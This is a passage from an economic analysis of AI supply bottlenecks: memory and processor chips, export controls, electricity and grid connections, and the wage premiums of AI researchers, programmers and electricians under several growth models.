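Better software could end a shortage by getting more work out of the same chips. One test, based on Song's model from section two, is whether total spending on AI output rises or falls as the output gets cheaper. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) has data for a small test of this kind. From October to November 2026, the average price users paid for a given amount of model output fell 39 percent, the amount they used rose 79 percent, and spending rose 8 percent.

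If the lower price caused all of the extra use, each 1 percent cut in price raised use by about 1.2 percent, barely enough to keep spending growing. Part of the extra use would have come anyway as more people adopted AI. Spending had grown 40 percent the month before. One month is very little evidence, but it suggests that cheaper models are not yet reducing the income available to pay for chips, and that the margin is thin. Whether rents then fall depends on whether the binding limit is the fixed stock or the throughput of the whole system.

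Phone and computer makers are already cutting back. TechNews gave weaker consumer demand as one reason for the slower price rises in the third quarter. CSIS reports that DRAM makes up as much as 30 percent of the cost of parts in some consumer electronics, and that Dell expected to raise its computer prices by 15 to 20 percent. Chips that phone makers go without are available for data centres, so these cutbacks ease the AI shortage a little.

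### Few suppliers, and laws that keep others out

The three big memory makers produce over 90 percent of the world's DRAM, and none has much reason to expand output quickly. IDC describes "deliberate supply discipline" among the major producers, which put profit ahead of volume, as section two would predict of firms with large existing sales. In the abstract of a talk for SEMI, a chip industry association, the analyst Mike Howard asks whether scarcity could become normal in the industry, because new tools, converted production lines and new fabs all take years. *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*, published by his employer, TechInsights, makes the same case, arguing that each generation of AI hardware needs more memory than the last.

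In earlier memory booms an outsider eventually expanded production while the established makers held back, as South Korean firms did in the late 1980s. The most likely outsiders now are CXMT and YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, but American rules hinder them. Both are on a Pentagon list of companies with links to China's military, and YMTC also faces Commerce Department restrictions. Apple has lobbied for permission to use Chinese memory in some products, while the three incumbents have lobbied against opening the market and against government intervention in general. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams 2026) describes American companies weighing their need for ordinary DRAM against longer-term risks.

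If the rules stay, part of the memory premium could last longer than it takes to build a factory, because the law would protect it. But the rules limit the effect of Chinese chips without removing it, since CXMT can still sell to Chinese companies, which then need less memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

American limits on selling AI processors to China make chips scarcer for Chinese developers. EconoTimes reported in late November that tighter controls could delay the next models from Z.AI and Moonshot AI, and that Nvidia had asked partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. But servers that can't go to one country can go to another, so the controls probably lower rents elsewhere for a time. They also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which could eventually add a competitor at every step except perhaps lithography.

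Nvidia and TSMC are also protected from competition in different ways. Nvidia's customers have written years of software for its chips, so switching is expensive, as it was for Windows users. TSMC's lead rests mostly on experience that Samsung and Intel have spent many years and a lot of money trying to match. Nvidia could keep much of its premium even after processors become plentiful, and in the nearest historical cases such premiums lasted decades. However, the big cloud companies can afford to design their own chips, while few of Microsoft's customers could have afforded to develop their own operating system.

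### A surplus of chips would not last

When a railway boom ends, the tracks remain, and later users get cheap transport for decades. Some people doubt that an AI bust would leave anything similar, because chips go out of date quickly. The investor Michael Burry has accused large technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, which makes their profits look larger.

Old chips have done better than Burry's argument implies. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100 chips that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. Ornn, which sells data on chip prices, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that free-to-download models keep old chips useful, because customers can run these models on rented hardware at a fraction of the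 price of closed models. All of this evidence comes from a shortage, when customers take old chips because they can't get new ones.

A B200 rented for about 3.2 times as much as an H100 in late November. If a glut pushed the B200's rent down to $1 an hour and the ratio held, an H100 would rent for about 31 cents an hour. Its electricity costs perhaps 10 to 15 cents an hour, so its owner would probably keep it running unless a newer chip needed the space or the power connection.

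How long the surplus lasts therefore depends mostly on how long chips keep working. Because sales have been doubling every nine months, about half of the computing power in use is less than nine months old. The table shows how much computing power would remain if purchases stopped.

| Years after purchases stop | If chips last six years | If chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
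| 2 | 98% | 64% |
| 3 | 94% | None |
| 4 | 85% | None |
| 5 | 61% | None |
| 6 | None | None |

Real purchases would slow rather than stop, so the decline would be gentler. A bust would still probably leave cheap computing for two to five years, and most of it would then disappear within a year or two. The high-bandwidth memory would disappear too, since packaging fixes it to the processor.

The factories would survive a crash, and they could keep new chips cheap even after the old ones stop working. But chipmakers cut investment after a crash, and some may leave the business, as most American DRAM producers did in 1985. If demand for AI recovered three or four years later, the existing chips would be ageing and the industry would have stopped expanding, so the premium could return.

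## Will electricity stay scarce for AI?

A shortage of electricity will probably hold back AI in parts of the United States until about 2030, more by delaying AI companies than by raising their costs. These companies spend so little on power compared with chips that they can pay several times the usual price for it. Manufacturers should gradually clear the backlog of orders for turbines and transformers, but grid connections depend on rules and permission, so they could stay slow for much longer.

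### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3 percent of the world's demand. That would average about 108 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt.

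Estimates of data centres' electricity use differ partly because they count different things. The Energy Institute's figure for 2025 is 788 terawatt-hours, but Our World in Data points out that this includes cryptocurrency mining. Data centres use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity and 5 percent of America's. AI-focused data centres probably use about 2 percent of America's.

Data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total demand grew 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption by 2030, or about 25 percent growth a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each year is growing much faster, about 2.5-fold a year, while the chips' energy efficiency improves by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At those rates, the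 power needed for each year's new chips grows by about 80 percent a year.

These trends can't both continue for long. The IEA thinks bottlenecks have made faster growth before 2030 less likely, so its forecast of 950 terawatt-hours partly reflects the shortage.

### Four shortages with different causes

A data centre may have to wait for power plants, gas turbines, transformers, switchgear, or permission to build and connect to the grid. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) warns that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, and it examines how weak supply chains for electrical equipment add to that risk.

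The waits below come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), from the energy research group RMI, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*. Transformer prices come from a supply-chain report carried by REGlobal, and electricity prices from the US Energy Information Administration.

| Limit | Wait in the United States | Recent change in price | What suppliers are adding |
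|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and power plants | About 2 years for solar with batteries, 4 for gas | Industrial electricity up 27% from 2019 to 2025 | Mostly solar and batteries |
| Gas turbines | 3 to 7 years | Makers rarely publish prices | More output from the main makers |
| Transformers and switchgear | About 2.5 years on average, up to 5 for the largest | Up 37 to 80% | New factories |
| Grid connection and consent | 2.5 to 5 years, sometimes longer | No market price | Changes to the rules in some regions |

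Power plants are the easiest of these to add. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 gigawatts in late 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that the United States will need 10 to 20 percent more natural gas and concludes that the industry can supply it. Rui Ma, a specialist in Chinese technology, toured China's AI hubs and found that people there treat energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

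American industrial customers paid 27 percent more per kilowatt-hour in 2025 than in 2019, but consumer prices rose about as much. The national average therefore shows no sign of a premium, though prices in some regions do. In 2025, electricity suppliers on the PJM grid, which stretches from New Jersey to Chicago, paid $14.7 billion to make sure they would have enough power, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Much of that money went to existing plants, so it was what Marshall called quasi-rent. PJM was short of generation largely because new plants were waiting to be connected to the grid. Works in Progress reports that the bill would have been 63 percent lower if 30 percent of the renewable projects stuck in the connection queue had been running.

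Turbines are harder to add. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power supply the turbines for more than three quarters of the gas plants under construction, according to RMI, and turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025. Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* reports severe limits on the production of rotor forgings and of the blades in the hottest part of the engine, so new assembly lines alone won't help much. GE Vernova planned to reach about 20 gigawatts a year in 2026, and Mitsubishi said in 2025 that it would double its output. Manufacturers have reason to expand cautiously, because American turbine orders boomed around 2000 and then collapsed.

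Reports about transformer waits often compare numbers that measure different things. The Next Web puts the wait at 24 to 30 months before the AI boom and at three to five years for the biggest units now. The average wait now is about 128 weeks, just under 30 months, which is still within the old range. The boom has probably lengthened the wait mainly for the largest transformers, which were already slow to arrive. Circuit breakers take nearly three years to arrive and high-voltage cable more than two, according to Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online book, reports that Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, is spending $6 billion on expansion and hiring 15,000 people over three years.

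Connecting to the grid is the least predictable step. The median wait for a new power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Few comparable records exist for data centres, so Newkirk and colleagues use the power plant figures as a stand-in.

The queue for grid connections exaggerates demand. In October 2025, requests to connect data centres to the main Texas grid totalled 143.5 gigawatts, although that grid's record demand for all uses was 85.9 gigawatts. Some developers request connections in several places for one project. Since 2000, developers have withdrawn 72 percent of requests to connect to American grids.

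A shortage of one input can also delay the supply of another. SemiAnalysis describes a utility that promises a data centre 500 megawatts for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and breakers any sooner. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation, and attributes this to shortages of power equipment. Some of those projects may also have lacked customers or money.

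### Is power really the limit?

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, argue that in 2024 the shortage of installed chips limited AI more than electricity did. American AI systems used about 65 terawatt-hours of electricity that year. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token (a word or part of a word), that is enough for 44,500 tokens a day for every person in the world, while actual use was about 125 tokens a day per person.

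The gap is poor evidence of spare electricity, because AI systems had already consumed those 65 terawatt-hours. Much of the power probably went to training or to partly idle chips, each token may have needed more energy than Litowitz and colleagues assume, and the estimate of use may be too low. They also report that Google alone was processing 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025, or about 4,000 a day per person.

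Litowitz and colleagues use a projection of 326 terawatt-hours for 2028, enough for 225,000 tokens per person per day. They call it an empirical question whether there will be enough copper, energy and chip factories for such an expansion. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) takes the 2028 figure as the point when power replaces chips as the limit, a conclusion Litowitz and colleagues don't draw.

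In a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In another analysis, of a hypothetical national AI project, Epoch AI concluded that for some time power would not limit the project more than chips would.

AI companies are already getting around grid limits by buying their own generating capacity. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on site. Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site capacity in part of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), and Google is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at one campus. Latitude Media describes a planned Texas site with up to 1.4 gigawatts of gas generators and no grid connection.

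Building gas plants on site doesn't remove the limit, because they need the same scarce turbines. The IEA calculates that a data centre that relies on its own gas plant has to build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it needs. It also found that only about a fifth of such American projects had started clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030. Anthropic, which would benefit from faster permits, estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. If both estimates are about right, on-site gas would cover between a third and a half of that need, two years after it was needed.

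### Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute

People often say that electricity is about a tenth of the cost of running AI chips. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) based that figure on Nvidia's older A100 chip, which rented for about $1 an hour and used about 10 cents of electricity an hour (about one kilowatt, including cooling, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour).

Electricity's share is now smaller. Newkirk and colleagues allow 131 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.31 kilowatts each at peak. At the 2025 average industrial price of 8.62 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about 11 cents an hour for each H100. This is about 8 percent of the $1.35 an hour that the previous section estimated for owning and running an H100, and about 4 percent of the $2.95 an hour that one rented for in late November 2026. At the $2.40 rent that Newkirk and colleagues use, electricity is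 3 percent of the rent at Houston's price and 10 percent at southeastern California's.

Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the cost of an H100-hour by about 8 percent. Chip owners could keep running through far larger increases. Suppose an owner could rent out an H100 for $2.95 an hour and would save 30 cents of other expenses by switching it off. Switching it off would make sense only once electricity reached about $2 a kilowatt-hour, more than twenty times the average industrial price. An aluminium smelter, which spends roughly a third of its costs on power, would close at a much lower price. Electricity is a small part of AI companies' costs, so they can absorb a large rise in its price, as builders could with the wages of Marshall's plasterers.

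### Is expensive power cheaper than waiting?

Newkirk and colleagues compared four ways to power a data centre with 100,000 H100s at sites across the continental United States: the grid, a private gas plant, and two kinds of solar farm with batteries. One solar design uses alternating current. The other uses only direct current, which requires less equipment and is 18 percent cheaper on average. The researchers then added the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits for power, at $2.40 per chip-hour.

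Based on electricity cost alone, the grid is usually cheapest. After including the cost of delay, direct-current solar is cheapest in 85 percent of locations, because a company can build it in two years. If a private gas plant takes three years to build instead of four, solar is cheapest in about 55 percent of locations and gas in 35 percent.

Solar power with batteries costs 27 cents a kilowatt-hour in West Texas, compared with 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. For 100,000 chips, the difference is about $200 million a year. Going without those chips for a year means losing $2.1 billion in rent, about ten times as much.

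This probably overstates the cost of waiting. A company without power can delay buying the chips, so it loses only the profit on them. At a rent of $2.40 and a cost of $1.35 per chip-hour, it loses $1.05. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that, in the median location, solar beats the grid only if a chip-hour is worth at least $1.61. At $1.05, the grid would be the better choice in more than half of locations. At the late 2026 rent of $2.95, the profit is $1.60, and the two options are about even in the median location. A company racing to train a better model may value its time much more highly.

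The solar results also come from a model, since only a few pilot sites have run entirely on direct current. They are for a site that has full power 99 percent of the time. The cost depends heavily on the cloudiest five days of the year, so two places with the same average sunshine can have very different costs, such as 21 cents in western Colorado and 61 cents in foggy northern California.

Even so, off-grid power limits how much the grid shortage can add to the price of compute. If an AI company can get off-grid power for 27 cents a kilowatt-hour within two years, it has no reason to pay a much larger premium for a grid connection that takes longer. The extra 21.5 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about 28 cents to an H100-hour, or roughly a tenth of its rent. Companies can do much of this computing at sunny sites, because model training doesn't have to happen near users.

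### Other customers pay part of the premium

When AI companies outbid others for electricity, people who have nothing to do with AI can end up paying more too. Newkirk and colleagues cite a study for the Virginia legislature that found typical households could pay up to $37 a month more because of data centres. They also cite a national projection of increases of up to 57 percent in some regions by 2030.

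How much households pay depends on local rules. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) explains that in some regions utilities pay power plants a reservation fee based on forecast demand, so a forecast of AI growth can raise bills before anyone builds a data centre. This doesn't happen in regions that pay only for electricity delivered. The IEA adds that data centres can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, because they spread its fixed costs over more sales.

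A utility that wants a new gas plant has to bid for turbine delivery slots against companies for which power is a minor expense. Utilities in poorer countries will probably wait longest, though good evidence is lacking.

The premium goes mainly to equipment makers and to owners of existing plants in regions short of electricity. The IEA studied share prices since ChatGPT's launch and found no general gain for energy companies from AI, but the shares of turbine and electrical equipment makers, and of some nuclear firms, became more closely tied to AI. A general energy shortage should have raised share prices across the sector.

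Some buyers will pay high prices for electricity long after the shortage ends. Tang and Zhao, in *Energy Access is the New Source of AI Advantage*, argue that the scarce part of AI has moved from models to chips and now to electricity, and that each becomes plentiful as it attracts investment. If they are right, electricity will too. They also describe Microsoft's 20-year contract for about 835 megawatts from a reactor that Constellation Energy plans to restart at Three Mile Island. Contracts like this pay for new supply, but they also lock in shortage prices.

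### Which delays can money shorten?

Investment should eventually end the shortages of turbines and transformers, since several firms make each and are expanding. That puts both in section seven's group of inputs whose price premiums halve in two to five years, but they are likely to take longer than memory chips did. Turbine makers are already selling deliveries for 2030, so the premium on turbines probably won't halve before 2029 and may last into the early 2030s. Large transformers have been scarce since about 2021, which already puts them at the top of the two-to-five-year range. A sharp fall in AI spending would end both shortages sooner, as weaker demand helped end the memory shortage in 2018.

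Money also pays for power plants, but a plant without a grid connection can supply only a customer next door. Getting connected depends on grid operators, state regulators and sometimes the neighbours. The utility AEP Ohio paused all new data centre connections. The IEA reports growing local opposition to data centres. According to a headline listed by Faster, Please!, lawsuits now challenge moratoria on them as unconstitutional. Pipelines face similar delays. The Information describes a 303-mile gas pipeline that took ten years to push through.

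Some of these delays could shrink quickly if the rules changed. American grids mostly handle connection requests in the order they arrive and charge almost nothing for them, so a valuable project can wait behind speculative ones. Works in Progress proposes auctioning faster treatment, which would let AI companies pay to move up. Texas lets new power plants connect before grid upgrades are finished if they accept that they may have to shut off at busy times, and its queue moves faster than any other American grid's. The IEA suggests similar terms for data centres, which could cut their use or switch to batteries for a few hours at peak demand.

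Britain built most of its national grid within about seven years of a 1926 law, so a determined government can build one fairly fast. A single law like that is much less likely in the United States, where authority over the grid is divided among federal regulators, fifty states and many local governments. The shortage of grid connections could therefore ease within a few years in Texas but last well into the 2030s elsewhere, even after turbines and transformers become easy to buy.

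## Will any specialized human roles stay scarce?

A few specialized roles will probably stay scarce into the 2030s. AI researchers now earn enormous pay premiums, but AI companies are trying harder to automate their work than almost anyone else's. Electricians take four or five years to train and AI can't yet do most of their work, but by 2024 there was no sign of a new premium in their pay. The law reserves some work for doctors and judges, and that protection could outlast the technical obstacles to automating it.

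All of this assumes the economy will still need people for something. Economists have modelled this question and reached opposite answers, largely because they make different assumptions about the last few tasks machines learn.

### The slowest tasks set the pace

In Jones and Tonetti's model, producing anything requires every task on a fixed list. A person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever costs less. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so doing more of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another.

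When a firm switches a task to a machine, the machine costs about as much as the worker did, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people.

Suppose machines could do some group of tasks in unlimited amounts for free. If those tasks make up a share s of all costs today, and σ is the elasticity, then:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

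Jones and Tonetti estimate that thinking work a person could do remotely makes up about a third of the economy. Making all of it free and unlimited would raise output by less than a fifth. Doing the same for 95 percent of the economy would multiply output by about 3.6, if people did no more of the remaining 5 percent than before.

Fitting the model to the American economy required an estimate of how many tasks machines already do. ChatGPT generated long lists of tasks for each industry and estimated how far firms had automated each one over the decades.

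| Year | Share of tasks done by machines in American private business |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% |
| 1975 | 55% |
| 2000 | 72% |
| 2023 | 81% |

The share of tasks left to people shrank by about 1.7 percent a year, so it halved roughly every 40 years. Workers concentrated on fewer tasks, which should have raised labour productivity by about 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. The measured rise was 2.3 percent, so this concentration would account for all of it, with no contribution from people getting better at their tasks or from any other source of progress. Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

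They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks that machines already did would have become very cheap and shrunk to a small share of income, as computing did.

The 87 percent figure is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

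### Why growth speeds up slowly

The second half of their study is about the future. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output helps produce more ideas. This loop speeds up growth, but the tasks still done by people limit it.

| | Machines improve as in the whole economy since 1950 | All machines improve as fast as computers did |
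|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks stay human |

Jones showed a newer run in a May 2026 talk, in which growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

In the slow case, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never learn the last 3 percent. In the long run, workers' share of income falls to zero if machines learn everything, but workers eventually receive all income if 3 percent of tasks stay human, because everything else is nearly free.

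Workers in general would receive that premium, which sounds like the largest in history. In the model, everyone earns the same wage and can move to any task that people still do, so no occupation earns more than another.

### Could automation come much faster?

In the model, inventions improve machines at every task in fixed proportions. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that inventors would target the bottleneck tasks, since those would pay best. Acemoglu's theory of directed invention, described in section two, supports this, although the long wait for a better car battery shows that strong incentives don't guarantee a quick solution.

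Coey also points out that the model treats all research as one thing, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. In fields such as software, AI is becoming something like an extra worker, and companies can add such workers far faster than a population grows. Coey does not build a model with these features, and admits that suggesting them is much easier than building one. Most of the data also predate modern AI.

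The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes how fast it predicts change will happen. The blogger forecasts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and that the economy will be growing at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Some weak links would remain, such as energy, but few would be human.

In the model, people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. Their share would fall to about 14 percent by 2040 at the average pace of automation since 1950, or about 9 percent at the computer industry's pace. To reach 1 percent by then, firms would have to automate 17 percent of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate. With an elasticity of 0.3, that would add about 25 percentage points a year to growth, close to the blogger's forecast. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining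 tasks, rather than about how much growth would follow.

Bayesian Investor's main evidence is the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. In November 2026, METR reported that this length was doubling every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. This is strong evidence about software, which makes up most of METR's tasks. The claim that the trend will hold for physical work is mostly extrapolation, and 2030 is very soon to build robots in large numbers even if the software is ready.

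### If machines learn all the necessary work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do any kind of work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Work is a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, or without its price rising forever. Energy production and the delivery of goods are probably bottlenecks. Restrepo calls the rest "accessory" work, which may include crafts, fine dining and perhaps the courts.

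He shows that computers end up doing all of the bottleneck work. If they did only part of it, the economy would have more and more of some necessary things and a fixed amount of others. Owners of compute would then gain by moving some of it to whatever was in short supply, until computers did some of everything necessary.

People can still work alongside the machines, but their pay has a ceiling:

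highest wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to do the worker's job

An employer would not pay a worker more than it costs to replace them with AI. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. An H100 GPU performs about 10^15, so matching a brain would take 10 to 1,000 of them. At the late November 2026 rent of $2.95 an hour for each GPU, that would cap wages at about $30 to $3,000 an hour. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a job needs, and AI may need far less than a brain does.

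The chip shortage described in section eight raises this ceiling on wages for as long as it lasts, because workers who save scarce compute are worth more. Better software lowers the ceiling by reducing the compute needed to replace each worker.

Accessory work can stay entirely human, but it pays less than the ceiling. It isn't automated because there are already more than enough people to do it. By this argument, the same surplus of workers may also keep its pay low.

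Workers' share of income eventually falls to zero in both Restrepo's model and the "full automation" version of Jones and Tonetti's. Neither Restrepo's result nor the weak-link model shows whether some necessary task will always need a person. Restrepo thinks even a therapist's human touch is replaceable, because a patient might prefer a tireless AI as skilled as the world's best therapists.

### Will people pay for a human?

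For some services, buyers may want a person even when a machine does the job equally well. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector and expects it to grow. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and waiters as well as artists.

Part of Imas's case is about what people buy as they get richer. Farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now, because people can eat only so much. He cites research that attributes over three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

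He also ran experiments with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. When a print was one of a kind, bids rose 44 percent if a person had made it and 21 percent if AI had. Buyers seem to feel that an AI image can always be copied, even if the seller promises otherwise. These results are reasonable evidence about art, where the maker's identity has always mattered, but much weaker evidence about nursing or childcare.

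Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives a simple example of how far this could go. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Human services can never provide more than a tenth of what machine-made goods can. Yet with one unit of human services and five of machine-made goods per person, people spend about 52 percent of their money on the human services. If the machine-made goods double to ten units, the figure rises to 99 percent, because an extra machine-made good is by then worth almost nothing.

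Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, for three reasons:

- Many other things will stay scarce too, such as beaches, patented products and land. Others, such as weapons and lawsuits, can absorb unlimited spending because each side wants to outspend the other.
- Inventors keep creating new things to buy. In his interview with Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian economist of the distant past who predicted that people would one day have enough yurts and yogurt and spend everything else on singers. Societies became vastly richer and still spend next to nothing on singers.
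- Human services take time to enjoy, and machine-made entertainment may become so good that few people will want to spare an evening for anything else.

Trammell's second point is the strongest, because it explains why incomes rose for so long without producing an economy of performers. Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison and that most relational jobs are ordinary, in sectors that employ nearly 50 million Americans. A doctor might use AI for everything except explaining the diagnosis, and patients might still pay extra for that explanation.

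Even if Imas is right, a preference for human workers does not make those workers scarce. Few parents would leave a baby with a machine, yet American childcare workers earned about $32,000 a year in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, well below the median worker's $49,500. Many people can look after children, so parents' preference protects the job without creating a wage premium. A famous singer does earn a premium, because nobody else can take that singer's place.

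### AI researchers

The pay of AI researchers is the clearest current case of a premium on a skill. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, more than ten times the median salary of an American software developer. These figures overstate the price of research skill because shares gain value as the company does, but no plausible correction would remove the premium.

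The supply of AI researchers has responded quickly to demand. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Universities can't have trained that many new researchers, so most must have come from other companies and fields. The hardest part of the skill to acquire may be experience with the largest training runs, because only a few companies can afford them.

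How long the premium lasts depends partly on whether compute can substitute for researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this from how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of compute. In the paper's basic version, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so when researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher.

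The other version uses the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its best models. Those experiments get more expensive as models grow, even though each calculation gets cheaper. In this version, the estimated elasticity is about −0.1. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

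The data cover 27 company-years and can't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. One version depends on the number of large experiments, which this assumption fixes in advance. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

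The choice matters for pay once AI can do research. Suppose AI agents multiply research labour by ten while compute stays the same, and labour and compute start with equal weight. With an elasticity of 2.58, an hour of research work loses about a quarter of its value. With an elasticity of 0.5, it loses 97 percent, and at lower elasticities it loses nearly everything, because there isn't enough compute to run experiments for all those researchers. The premium would then pass from researchers to the owners of compute. Compute is growing too, which would soften the fall.

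AI is not yet a full substitute for human researchers. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the agents would probably do worse on research work as a whole.

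The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. For now the company is using AI to make its researchers more productive, which tends to raise their value. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has raised research productivity by about 9 percent. If the gain reached about 15 percent per point, progress would start to accelerate without more people or compute, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

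Tasks with easily checked results will probably be automated first. Choosing which expensive experiment to run is harder to check and to learn, so the few people who do it well may keep a wage premium after ordinary research engineers lose theirs. If agents keep improving at close to their 2026 pace, the average researcher's premium will probably halve by about 2030. That is near the short end of section seven's range of 5 to 20 years for specialized workers.

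### Programmers

AI has made writing code much easier, and other work now limits how much software gets finished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

The gap is about what the weak-link model predicts. Suppose writing code is half of the work, the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest is Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, and coding rises by 180 percent while the rest stays the same. Output then rises by 30 percent. Each unit of the remaining work becomes about 2.4 times as valuable, and each unit of code loses over 90 percent of its value. The match is partly luck, because the half share is an assumption and 180 percent is the top of the range. Some of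 the increase may also come from longer code rather than more useful code.

The remaining work includes deciding what to build, reviewing and testing changes, and persuading people to use the result. Experienced programmers do more of this work than beginners, so AI should help them more. In the same interview, Imas said that demand for senior engineers seemed to be rising while hiring of juniors was slightly below trend. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen later found, in August 2026, that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

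Senior programmers' advantage may not last long, because only its limited ability keeps AI out of reviewing and testing, and technical skills go out of date quickly even without AI. Trammell notes that a company may not want a person to do the last tenth of a job if the person is slower or less reliable than the AI that did the rest.

### Electricians and line workers

Jones and Tonetti say people will probably still do the rewiring in renovated buildings for several more decades. Old buildings are all different, and an electrician often has to find out what is behind a wall before deciding what to do. Data centres and the grid also need a lot of electrical work.

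Most American electricians train in apprenticeships that last four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year. Line workers, who install and repair power lines, usually train for three or four years. Employers have to hire apprentices, and experienced workers have to teach them, so training can't expand quickly.

If these workers were already a bottleneck, their pay should have risen faster than pay in similar trades. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for median annual pay show little sign of this up to 2024.

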